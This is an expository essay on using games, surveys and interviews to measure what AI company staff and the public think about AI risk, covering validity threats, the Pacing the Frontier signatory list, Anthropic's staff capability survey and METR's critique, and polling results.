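# Using games to measure what AI lab staff and the public think about AI risk

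## What it means to measure an attitude with a game

In game-based assessment, a researcher builds or adapts a game, records the players' choices and infers a trait or an opinion from them. Employers already use such games to screen job applicants. The same method might show what people think about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). It is especially attractive for studying staff at the companies that build AI, who may worry about their jobs, shares and reputations when they answer a survey.

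In *AI CEO*, a browser game, the player runs an AI company and watches a row of meters. One shows the company's market value, which starts at $1 billion. Another starts at 5% and shows "X-Risk", or existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Suppose that in a game like this, a new model is ready, but the safety team wants six more months of testing and a rival is about to launch. The player can ship the model or delay it, and she chooses to ship it.

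We can't tell from the log why she clicked to ship. She may not worry much about AI, or she may worry a lot but have wanted to beat the rival. She may also have been curious what happens when the X-Risk meter fills up, thought that a chief executive would ship, or learned from two earlier delays that delaying loses the game.

### Attitudes, and the formats that might capture them

The researcher wants to use that click to measure an attitude. *Contemporary AI attitude scale research*, a review of questionnaires on the subject, takes its definition from the psychologists Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken: a tendency to evaluate something "with some degree of favor or disfavor". An attitude to AI risk is therefore an evaluation of the danger and of what anyone should do about it. This differs from a forecast, because two engineers may both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and still disagree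 about whether to halt development or accept the risk for the benefits.

Attitudes have a cognitive, an emotional and a behavioural side, and *Attitudes towards AI* describes a scale with items on all three. Researchers normally measure attitudes with questionnaires like this. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* used the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) alongside a task on spotting synthetic faces. Respondents to the GAAIS rate 20 statements from 1 to 5, including "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister", so they can easily tell what the researcher wants to know.

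People often group together four formats that add some kind of play, but the formats differ in what the researcher records and can infer.

| Format | What the researcher records | What the researcher infers |
|---|---|---|
| Gamified questionnaire | Answers to visible questions, placed inside a story | The player's attitude, scored as on paper |
| Game-based assessment | Choices in the game, sometimes also timing and clicks | The player's attitude, through a scoring rule that links choices to it |
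| Persuasive game | Often nothing; at most, opinions before and after | Whether the game changed minds |
| Tabletop exercise | Moves and arguments of people in assigned roles | How a crisis or a race might unfold |

A gamified questionnaire is a questionnaire with game elements added, and it would still work as a test without them. In *Are serious games an alternative to traditional personality questionnaires?*, Ramos-Villagrasa, Fernández-del-Río and colleagues (2024) set the items of a standard personality test on a space base, where players have to convince an artificial intelligence that they are human, not an alien or an android. The items and the five-point answer scale stayed the same, and the puzzles did not count towards the score. The game setting may still affect the results, since the 98 students who took both versions scored substantially higher on conscientiousness in the game.

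A game-based assessment has no questions. Landers and Sanchez, in *Game-based, Gamified, and Gamefully Designed Assessments for Employee Selection*, describe it as a method in which the assessor infers people's traits from how they play a game. The ship-or-delay choice is an assessment of this kind. The result depends on the scoring rule, and someone has to justify the inference that a player who shipped in round four is relaxed about AI risk.

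Persuasive games aim to change players' attitudes. In CivAI's non-profit-style demo *We Need to Talk*, players argue aloud with AI characters, and its makers say they want players to come away thinking that AI is already "freakishly advanced" and that making it safe will be hard. That is a legitimate aim, but a survey of players afterwards would partly reflect the makers' message. Games built to measure attitudes can also change them, so the two purposes are less separate than the table suggests. Players of *Eternagram* (2024), a game built to assess climate attitudes, finished with attitudes closer to the conditions in its fictional world.

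A tabletop exercise is a facilitated role play in which participants act for governments, companies or other parties as a scenario unfolds. The best-known one on AI is Intelligence Rising, which academics have been refining since 2019. Participants sit around a table covered with cards and dice (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI*, 2025). *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from the game about how a race between AI developers might go. These lessons concern the situation rather than the participants' attitudes. If a participant playing a defence minister orders a crash AI programme, we learn something about how she thinks ministers behave, but possibly nothing about what she would want a minister to do.

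### What a game might add

Advocates of games as research tools make three claims for them, and the most important for AI company staff is that people are less guarded when they play. Questionnaires suffer from social desirability bias, which means that people's answers shift because they want to look good. Psychologists, following Delroy Paulhus, separate two forms of it. Impression management is aimed at other people. For example, an employee who thinks her company is moving recklessly might still agree on a questionnaire that it takes safety seriously, because she suspects her manager will see the results. Self-deception can occur even when nobody else will see the answers. A colleague with a large shareholding might sincerely believe that the risks are under control, partly because it would be hard to go to work believing otherwise.

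Pérez, Castro and López (2023), in *Serious Games and AI*, argue that games lower inhibitions and make sensitive topics easier to discuss. *The role of personality traits and moral disengagement in academic dishonesty* repeats the stronger claim that game-related assessments reduce dishonest responses and give more authentic insight into attitudes. There was little evidence for this claim when Ramos-Villagrasa, Fernández-del-Río and Castro (2022), in *Game-related assessments for personnel selection*, reviewed 34 articles on hiring and found only one that had examined faking. That article favoured the game, but the reviewers concluded that the advantages of such assessments over conventional tests were "fewer than imagined".

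Even if the claim holds, it probably holds only for impression management. A player busy responding to a rival's launch may stop thinking about who will read the log. But a shareholder who has talked himself out of worrying about AI risk will not worry about it in the game either.

Another claimed advantage of games is that they put attitudes in a concrete context. A survey respondent can agree that AI companies should put safety first without giving anything up. In a game, a player who acts on that principle loses revenue while a rival launches. *AI Lab*, a hobby project about running an AI research lab, is meant to make players "feel the incentive to cut corners".

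Immersion and ecological validity get confused here. Immersion is absorption in the game to the point that the player stops attending to the room around her. Ecological validity is how closely the test situation resembles the real one that the result is meant to inform. A gripping game about a robot uprising can be very immersive but have almost no ecological validity for a release decision at an AI company. A dull exercise with a real release checklist, a budget and two disagreeing colleagues could closely resemble that decision without being immersive.

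Immersive formats can change how a risk feels. In the two experiments of *The As-If Machine* (2026), a personalised AI simulation made long-term policy risks, neither of them about AI, feel closer than an expert-written text did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The simulation was personalised as well as immersive, so immersion may not account for the whole effect. Making a risk feel closer also does not necessarily make people's answers about it truer. The engineering study *An investigation on using serious gaming to study human decision-making* compared an interactive game with a written account of the same decision because of concern that a game might induce unrepresentative behaviour.

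The remaining claim, that a game records behaviour rather than statements, is true in a limited sense. The player acts under pressure and does not have to describe herself. But pressing "delay" in a game does not delay a real release, so no investor calls and no colleague loses a bonus. The click is somewhere between saying that one would delay a release and actually delaying one.

### Four distortions

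The features that make a game attractive can also push players' choices away from their own views. A *story effect* is the change in answers caused by events in the scenario, as when a player who has just watched an AI shut down a power grid delays the next release for that reason alone. An *immersion effect* is the difference between answers in the full game and answers in a plain-text version with the same events and choices. An *incentive effect* is the part of a choice that the player makes because it helps them win or is fun to try. A *role effect* is the part that comes from the character the player was given, as when a cautious person releases the model because they were told to act as an ambitious founder.

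Nobody knows how large a story effect might be, but people's views can shift a lot after a discussion that involves no game. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability of existential risk from unimpeded AI development was 50% before the event and 70% after it. This is a forecast rather than an attitude, and the attendees had chosen to come. Still, a designer who puts a catastrophe in round three should expect it to affect players' responses in round four.

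Incentives are just as much a part of a game. *A browser game about AI safety* acknowledges making "tradeoffs for fun". Nearly every game designer has to make them, and each one gives players a reason for their choices that is unrelated to their opinions.

### Validity when there is no answer key

Whether the researcher can infer an attitude from the click is a question of validity. *Validity Threats in Quantitative Data Collection with Games* (Gundry and Deterding, 2019) starts from the psychologist Samuel Messick's definition of validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the *interpretations* and actions that people base on a score. A game is therefore never valid in itself. The same log may strongly support the claim that players delay more often when the rival is far behind, yet give no support to the claim that players think AI is dangerous.

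Gundry and Deterding also use a typology by William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell, which divides the judgement into four parts. A researcher might find that AI company staff ship more often than members of the public and conclude that the staff worry less.

- Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the two groups really differ, or whether a small sample produced the gap by chance.
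- Internal validity concerns what explains the gap. Staff may simply have played more strategy games and know that aggressive openings win.
- Construct validity concerns whether shipping reflects an attitude to AI risk at all, as opposed to competitiveness, boredom or a misread button.
- External validity concerns whether the result would hold with other staff, another game or a real release meeting. Ecological validity is part of this.

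Construct validity is hard to establish for attitudes. Researchers can compare scores from a reasoning game with an established ability test, employers can see whether high scorers do well in the job, and anyone can eventually check a forecast against what happened. But nobody can look up a person's true attitude to AI risk. The obvious comparison is with a questionnaire, which the game was meant to improve on. If the two agree perfectly, the game has added nothing, and if they disagree, the game may have drawn out a franker answer or may have measured something else.

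The case that a game measures an attitude therefore has to rest on several kinds of evidence. One is convergent validity, which means that a measure agrees reasonably well with other measures of the same thing. For AI risk, a natural comparison is the ten-item version of the GAAIS in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (2026), which uses data from 1,406 people in the UK. The Threats of Artificial Intelligence scale, which *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* lists among the alternatives, may be more relevant because it focuses on fear. The comparison makes most sense among people with little reason to hide their views, such as anonymous members of the public.

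*From Play to Validity*, by Fadillah, Hidayat and Santoso, examines a six-stage game designed to measure conscientiousness. The game's scores agreed somewhat with those from an established questionnaire, but the correlation of 0.35 means the two shared only about 12% of their variation. That single correlation also hid large differences between stages. The first two stages sharply separated more conscientious players from less conscientious ones, while the other four hardly separated them at all. Interviews with ten players suggested that crowded screens and similar-looking options were to blame. Even in one of the first two stages, a player explained a decision by saying "I chose the easiest option".

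The rest of the evidence that a game measures attitudes to AI risk would come from comparisons whose results could count against it. Scores should have little to do with gaming experience or how much players like gambling. People who campaign for a halt to AI development should score differently from people who campaign against regulating it. Players should change their choices when the danger in the scenario grows, but not when only the artwork changes. Each result, if it came out as predicted, would rule out one rival explanation for players' choices.

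### No validated game so far

As of December 2026, there appears to be no validated game that measures attitudes to AI risk. There are games that teach about the risk, exercises that explore it and questionnaires on attitudes to AI in general.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the experiment closest to this. Online participants played in pairs, each acting for a company in a technological race, and chose Safe or Unsafe development each round. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half and had a higher immediate payoff. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2. The chance of a setback that wiped out all earnings from the game increased with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

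The 338 players in the main analysis chose Unsafe 58% of the time. The instructions described a "technological race" without mentioning AI, and nobody asked the players what they thought of AI, so the figure doesn't show that a majority favours reckless AI development. The setback also hit only the winner, so no player had to weigh harm to anyone else, which is most of what people argue about in debates over AI risk.

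The experiment is more useful as a warning that choices in such a game may reflect the rival's behavior more than the player's own attitude to risk. Before the race, Fernández Domingos and Han measured each player's willingness to take risks with a choice between gambles. This measure did not predict Unsafe choices, but the rival's previous move did. In a model that included the previous round's moves and positions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen it. This result came from an exploratory analysis, after their two preregistered hypotheses failed, and they caution against reading it as cause and effect. There was weaker evidence that players also brought tendencies of their own, since those who opened with Unsafe tended to choose it more later on. A designer who wants to measure the player's own view might start with the opening move, because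 it comes before any rival has acted.

Pérez and colleagues point out that most games need their own validation, because games differ in design and purpose. Evidence that one game measures conscientiousness well therefore doesn't show that a game about shipping an AI model measures attitudes to AI risk.

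## Deciding whether direct questions are enough

Nobody has validated a game that measures attitudes to AI risk, so a researcher who wants one has to build and test it. The same time and money could go to interviews, an anonymous survey or a poll. A game is worth building only if it could plausibly reveal something those methods miss.

AI company staff have already told researchers and newspapers a surprising amount about what they think, though there is some truth in the usual complaint that they won't share their views. There is also some truth in the usual complaint about the public, that people will answer any question but have hardly thought about the subject.

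### Interviews with AI researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at companies with the most advanced models, four had left such a company and nine were academics. The other five worked at other technology firms or at nonprofits.

The interviews were about a possible feedback loop in which AI systems build ever better AI systems until people can no longer follow or steer the process. Twenty of the 25 researchers named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that it would make all the other risks worse.

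Field and colleagues kept participants anonymous by default and let them skip questions and review their quotes. People spoke fairly freely under those conditions. A researcher at one of the leading companies, when asked whether companies would keep such powerful systems to themselves, predicted that "the FBI would raid them".

Company researchers and academics disagreed about how close automated AI research was. Most of the company researchers saw a clear path to it through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. The gap may exist partly because company staff see the progress first-hand, and partly because academics who believe in rapid progress tend to leave for the companies.

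Social pressure may also explain some of it. A company researcher told Field and colleagues that leaders raise these worries themselves and "encourage us to think about them". A PhD student said that anyone who raises them in academic circles risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If both are right, social pressure encourages company staff to express worry and academics to hide it. A game designer who assumes that company staff always understate their concern could therefore correct the results in the wrong direction.

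The interviews can't show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and only 14% agreed to take part. They found seven participants by searching for papers with phrases such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Researchers who think the subject is silly were less likely to be invited and probably less likely to accept. Field developed the coding scheme alone, and Claude, which is made by one of the companies under discussion, sorted participants' positions into the categories used in the charts.

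None of these weaknesses has much to do with people hiding their views. Most of the same 182 people might also have ignored an invitation to play a game.

### What 1,134 signatures show about fear

In July 2026 a much larger group of staff publicly signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. It asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

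On 28 July akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) posted a copy of the signatory list on the code-sharing site GitHub. It had 1,134 entries, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, later gave the total as 1,324.

The 867 names show that many staff will express concern about AI in public. But this statement was about as safe to sign as one could be. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the boss, and in some teams refusing may have been more awkward than signing.

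The 267 anonymous entries are harder to interpret. They show that at least 267 people agreed with the statement and preferred not to be named publicly, but the list doesn't record why. Some may have feared their employer, while others may have worried about online abuse, a visa or a future job, or may simply dislike publicity.

The list also omits anyone who was too nervous to sign even anonymously. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, of whom 76 sign by name and 24 sign anonymously. The other 900 might all disagree with the statement, or 500 of them might agree with it but be afraid to sign. The list would look the same in both cases, so the 24% of signatories who withheld their names can't be used to estimate how many staff are afraid to speak.

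Most lab staff did not sign the statement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a commentary by thezvi, reproduces an estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts that 9.8% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI, and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. These figures are rough, and many of the people counted work in sales or operations and may never have seen the statement.

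Comparing employers is a little more informative. Roughly a third of the Google entries in akrolsmir's copy are anonymous, compared with fewer than a fifth of the OpenAI entries, with Anthropic in between. OpenAI had endorsed the statement, and Google is not among the endorsers that Stan names. This pattern would fit people hiding their names more when their employer hasn't taken a side, but it could equally reflect Google's size, its rules on talking to the press or how the organisers approached people there.

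An older letter offers similar evidence. The Hill reported in 2024 that 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it to complain that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Six signed anonymously. People may well hide their names more often when they criticise their employers than when they agree with them, but this letter can't settle the question because it had only 13 signatories, and some had already left their companies.

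Even a named signature is weak evidence of what the person thinks. thezvi argues that the organisers deliberately kept the wording ambiguous so that people with quite different views could sign. Signatories' public comments do show a range of views. One Anthropic employee wrote that the current pace was not yet dangerous. Another called building machines smarter than people, without a known way to control them, "an insane and suicidal thing to do". An OpenAI employee described "a bit of a conflicted endorsement". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many signatories and said that "they don't want a pause". That may be true of the people he talked to, but others plainly want to slow down soon.

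A researcher could tell these positions apart without a game by asking each signatory a few follow-up questions: when AI companies should slow down, who should decide, and what the signatory would give up for a slowdown.

### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

Staff answers sometimes have consequences. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) put the risk of a catastrophe from automated research and development at "very low". The company's most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to show that the model could not yet do a researcher's job.

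In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes in unusual detail how a staff survey can go wrong.

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people would have ticked that box whether they each thought the chance was 1% or 45%, a difference that is critical to a claim that the risk is very low. METR suggested adding an option below 1%, or letting staff enter any percentage.

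METR thought it plausible that the survey's framing also nudged staff towards describing the model as less capable. Anthropic told respondents at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher tier of its safety policy, and the label on the key table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Five of the 16 staff at first gave an answer other than the lowest one, and Anthropic followed up by direct message to ask what they had meant. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five either had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly gave the lower answer. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, and it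 expected the company to correct this.

METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Still, Anthropic could tell who had given which answer, and it contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk. Anyone who remembers that may choose the lowest-risk answer next time to avoid a conversation.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with the evidence for it. By then Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating any risky field of research, and METR had its own test results. METR also disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication of the review, though Anthropic did not do so.

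The survey collected forecasts about the model rather than attitudes to risk, but staff would feel the same pressures in an attitude survey. Most of the faults could be fixed with more respondents, neutral wording, finer answer options and an outside organisation to collect the replies, so that the employer never sees who said what. Anthropic has already increased the number of respondents, polling 130 staff in a later survey about its Mythos model (METR, 2026).

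### Fear of dismissal

Staff may also fear for their jobs. Suppose an AI company dismisses a safety researcher who has been in contact with an outside evaluator. The company says the researcher broke its rules on sensitive information, and the researcher says the real reason was an unwelcome warning about safety.

Colleagues may have no way to tell which account is right, but either one may make them wary of researchers who want to study their attitudes. They will conclude that contact with outsiders can get people fired, whether for being careless, as the company says, or for being candid, as the dismissed researcher says. A study of attitudes to AI risk is also contact with an outsider, even when the questions are part of a game. Staff may be more suspicious of a game, because the software records every click.

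A dismissal like this would also limit what earlier evidence can show, because interviews and signatures from before it may reflect a more relaxed atmosphere than the one after it.

### Which way the pressures push

A stake is something a person can gain or lose from an answer or from the issue itself. AI company staff have several stakes, and not all of them encourage the same answer.

| Pressure | Likely effect on the worry that staff express | Would secrecy remove it? |
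|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to the employer | Lowers it | Partly, since some people would feel disloyal even in private |
| Shares in the company | Lower it | Not if the owner has come to believe that the risks are under control |
| Confidentiality agreements | Lead to vague answers or none | Only if the questions avoid company information |
| Fear of dismissal | Pulls answers towards the company's position | Yes, if staff trust the promise of secrecy |
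| Colleagues' opinions | Pull answers towards the view of the team | Mostly |
| Safety-minded leaders | Raise it | Partly, since people also come to share their leaders' views |
| Pride in the technology | Raises it, because a dangerous model is also an impressive one | No |

Interviews by Field and colleagues help explain the last row. Some of the more sceptical interviewees pointed out that AI companies answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. An engineer who says the next model might escape human control is also implying that the team has built something extraordinary.

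These pressures could roughly cancel out in one company and add up in another. Suppose two employees are equally and moderately worried. One works on a safety team whose leaders talk about catastrophe, and tells an interviewer that AI could kill everyone. The other sells AI services, expects to sell shares next year, and tells the interviewer that people exaggerate the danger. A survey would record a large disagreement between them, even though they hardly disagree.

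A survey of current staff also misses the people who felt most strongly and left. According to Axios' *AI+* (2026), by February 2026 some AI experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had quit in protest or gone public with grave concerns. If worried staff leave faster than their less worried colleagues, average worry among those who remain will fall even if nobody changes their mind. Researchers can interview former staff, as Field and colleagues did. Former staff may speak more freely, but they may also have grievances.

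The company's position can change too. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that by the end of July 2026, AI leaders broadly agreed that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need for one. An OpenAI employee who called for a slowdown that week was repeating the chief executive, but might have looked disloyal for doing so a few years earlier. Researchers therefore have to record what the company was saying at the time, because pressure to conform can lower the worry that employees express in one year and raise it in the next.

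### What the public says

Researchers have plenty of direct answers from the public. Anthropic (2026) commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 for a series called the Anthropic Public Record. The survey's national margin of error was 0.6 percentage points.

The most common fear was losing jobs to AI (64% of respondents), followed by people losing the ability to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). Respondents were more worried about people misusing AI for crime, surveillance or terrorism than about AI "going rogue". Seventy-one percent, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, thought the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI.

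Anthropic paid for this poll and chose the questions, which is a reason for some caution, but it also published unflattering results. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, fewer than trusted any other institution on the list. An independent poll by the Pew Research Center found similar unease. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that 50% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned.

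Polls like these are enough to find out whether Americans support AI regulation. Few members of the public have an employer who cares what they think about it, so a game would probably add little.

Finer questions are less reliable because the answers depend heavily on how the pollster asks them. The best-known demonstration is *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941), in which the pollster Donald Rugg reported that 62% of Americans said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% of a similar group said it should forbid them. Forbidding something means the same as not allowing it, but "forbid" sounds harsher. "Pause", "slow down" and "pace" may well differ in the same way. thezvi credits the success of *Pacing the Frontier* partly to its organisers' choice of "pacing" over the words that earlier campaigns had used.

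Some results of the Anthropic Public Record suggest the same sensitivity, although it was not a wording experiment. When respondents could choose up to three measures to make sure that AI benefits humanity, 44% chose "prioritizing safety over growth" and only 27% chose slowing AI development for safety. A respondent could want the first without the second, but a company that puts safety ahead of growth will often have to slow down, and probably few respondents had thought through the difference. Support for government action also shrank when the questions became specific. Of eight areas in which the government might act, privacy and child safety were the only ones where a majority favoured more than a minimal role.

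The format of a question matters as much as its wording. YouGov measured hopes by having respondents pick three from a list of 17. For fears, it showed them 20 harms and let them mark as many as they liked, then rate how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone above the lowest point as worried. With three picks each, the average hope could not score above about 18% (three divided by 17), whereas every fear could have reached 100%. The top hope, curing diseases, got 48% and the top fear got 64%, but Anthropic warns that the two sets of numbers aren't comparable, so the gap doesn't show that Americans fear AI more than they hope for anything from it.

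### How knowledge changes the answers

Knowing more about AI doesn't always go with worrying less. In the Anthropic Public Record, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. But worry rose with education, and was nearly ten points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those whose education ended at high school or earlier.

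Neither comparison shows that learning about AI changes anyone's mind. People who are relaxed about a technology tend to start using it sooner, and graduates more often do work that AI can now do. The before-and-after survey of the Harvard audience is better evidence that views can change, though it covers only one event.

People's fears don't always come from experience either. Only about a fifth of the respondents who worried about becoming dependent on AI said that losing it tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. Many of the worried respondents are judging something that hasn't happened to them, and their judgements may change once it does, though they may be right about society in general or right to be careful themselves.

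### Attitude scales

An attitude scale combines the answers to several questions, which reduces the effect of any one question, such as one that contains a loaded word. The ten-item GAAIS-10 is practical for a study that also includes a game, because it takes only a minute or two. The full GAAIS scores positive and negative attitudes separately. A person can agree that AI has many beneficial uses and also that it is dangerous, and a single score from "against" to "in favour" would hide that.

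The Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI), by Christian Krägeloh and colleagues, likewise scores positive and negative attitudes separately. This matters for AI company staff, who may hold both. On a single scale, an engineer who is enthusiastic about AI in medicine and terrified of losing control of it would score near the middle, as would someone who has no feelings about AI.

Neither scale fully measures attitudes to AI *risk*, however. The items concern AI in general, and a person could agree with every negative one without having a view on whether companies should delay a release. The items also suit the public better than specialists. For example, "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister" is an odd statement to put to someone who trains models for a living. For staff, a researcher would need to add plain questions about what companies and governments should do, and what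 they should give up to do it. A game would then have to improve on those questions to be worth using.

### Concealed views and unsettled views

The two complaints at the start of this section imply that staff conceal settled views, while the public's views are unsettled. Political scientists have long suspected that the public's views are unsettled. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse used interviews with the same Americans over several years. On a typical political issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 expected if they had all tossed a coin. Converse concluded that many of them had no real opinion and answered more or less at random.

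AI is newer and more technical than most political issues, so some answers about it are probably not firm. But support for government involvement looks solid. At least 63% of respondents in every state wanted it, and random answers would not produce support that far above half everywhere. Support was also about the same among the heaviest users of AI (74%) as in the whole sample (71%), although those users worried less about every harm on the list. People may have settled on wanting oversight in general without having firm opinions on particular measures.

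Staff who work on AI every day are often unsure too. One Google researcher, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* after ten years in the field, described being "surprised again and again" by the speed of progress. An OpenAI signatory didn't know what form the tools for pacing AI should take. If Anthropic's explanation is right, several of the 16 people in its survey had misread the question or changed their minds after a short exchange of messages.

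METR's own survey is the clearest sign that technical people can be inconsistent about their own work. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, most of them outside the big AI companies, how much AI tools helped them. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, but questions about the value of their work produced medians between 1.4 and 2 times. Some gap is reasonable because speed and value are different, but answers also differed between two value questions that METR had designed to give equivalent answers.

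METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value. METR's best guess is that they remembered its earlier experiment, in which software developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points. If so, knowing one result changed how experts described their own daily work. Here, too, people were estimating facts rather than expressing attitudes, and attitudes may be harder to change. Nobody seems to have checked whether that is true for AI company staff.

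Before building a game, a researcher can cheaply check whether staff conceal their views by comparing named and anonymous answers. Suppose 400 staff agree to take part, with a random half answering under their own names and the rest anonymously. If 30% of the named group and 50% of the anonymous group want their company to slow down, the 20-point gap is an estimate of how many people conceal that view when others can identify them. This comparison would miss anyone who doesn't trust the promise of anonymity. For them, the researcher could use an indirect question such as a list experiment, which hides each person's answer even from the researcher.

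If people's views are unsettled, their answers should change with the wording or the date. The researcher could ask the same people the same questions a month later, and give random halves of the sample slightly different wordings. If a third of respondents switch sides in a month without major news about AI, they probably had no firm view. Staff and the public should both be checked for concealment and for unsettled views, because some members of the public will conceal things and some staff will be undecided. An undecided employee is more likely to repeat whatever the company says, so both problems can occur in the same person.

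### What a game would have to do

If the checks show that staff conceal their views, the game has to make honest play feel safer than an honest answer to a direct question. It might do so by putting the player in charge of a fictional company and asking nothing about the real one. A player whose manager saw the log could then say that choosing to delay a release was only a move in a game.

That excuse protects the player only because her choice might have nothing to do with what she thinks, so the researcher can't safely infer her opinion from it. A more believable excuse makes the choice weaker evidence. A game could get around this by using many choices to estimate the opinion of a whole group rather than of each player, but a list experiment does the same for much less money.

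People with unsettled views need almost the opposite design. They have nothing to hide, so there is no point in disguising the subject. They lack information and a reason to think about the subject, and a game can provide both by making them choose between, say, a delayed cancer drug and an untested model. But the story effect then helps to create the opinion that the game measures, pushing players towards caution if the untested model causes a disaster and away from it if the delay costs lives.

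The researcher would therefore need to write several versions of the story with different outcomes, assign players to them at random, and give everyone the same short questionnaire before play, straight after it and some weeks later. Even then, the results would describe what people think after considering certain events, and the researcher should report them that way. They wouldn't show what the public thinks today, which a poll can measure better.

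A single game is unlikely to work well for both wary staff and undecided players. A game that is set in a fictional company and disguises its purpose suits wary staff but does little to help undecided players form a view, while a game that explains the issues openly will make wary staff more guarded. If named and anonymous answers match, and people give the same answers a month later, the researcher can use the questionnaire and skip the game.

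## Turning survey questions into choices inside a story

A game's designer has to decide what players will choose between. The safest starting point is an existing survey question, because researchers know how people answer it and can compare those answers with what players do. Converting it into a choice takes five steps, and the question's meaning can shift along the way. The designer picks the question, states the attitude behind it, finds a moment in a story where that attitude would decide a choice, writes the options, and settles the scoring before anyone plays.

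### One question, step by step

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing down AI with three statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was "I support government regulation that slows down AI development". Another replaced "support" with "oppose", which helps identify respondents who agree with everything.

The statement suits a game because a player can act on it. Many good survey items are harder to act on. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) used three items on perceived harm, including "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people". People answered the three very consistently (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.93). But few decisions would depend on that belief alone, since two players who share it could still disagree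 about what to do.

Statements that combine two ideas also cause trouble. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts whether "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time". An engineer at an AI company could think that safety work slows progress but is worth the time, so the statement is less suitable for AI company staff than it looks.

The next step is to write down the attitude behind the chosen statement, including what a person who holds it would give up. Here the attitude might be that the player would rather have slower AI development, enforced by the government, than faster development without such rules, even if useful products arrive later. Writing this out shows that the statement covers both how fast AI should develop and who should control the speed. An engineer who wants companies to slow down voluntarily, and trusts no government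 to make them, would disagree with the statement despite being very worried about AI. A scene in which a chief executive delays a launch would therefore measure a different attitude.

Suppose instead that the game takes place in an invented country, where a panel of residents must settle a dispute over a bill. The bill would make companies wait about a year for a government licence before training AI systems larger than today's. The player is a resident on the panel and has the deciding vote. People have fewer preconceptions about how a resident should behave than about how a minister or company founder should, which limits the role effect. Before voting, the player learns that the larger systems would help hospitals diagnose a rare disease, and that outside testers can't yet predict how such systems will behave. The story has nothing go wrong before the vote, because a disaster would add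 a story effect.

The player could then choose between three options:

- Vote for the bill. Companies wait for a licence, and the hospitals wait with them.
- Vote against the bill. The hospitals get the new systems this year, and nobody outside the companies checks them first.
- Vote for a weaker bill. The hospitals get the new systems this year, and the government knows about them but can't stop them.

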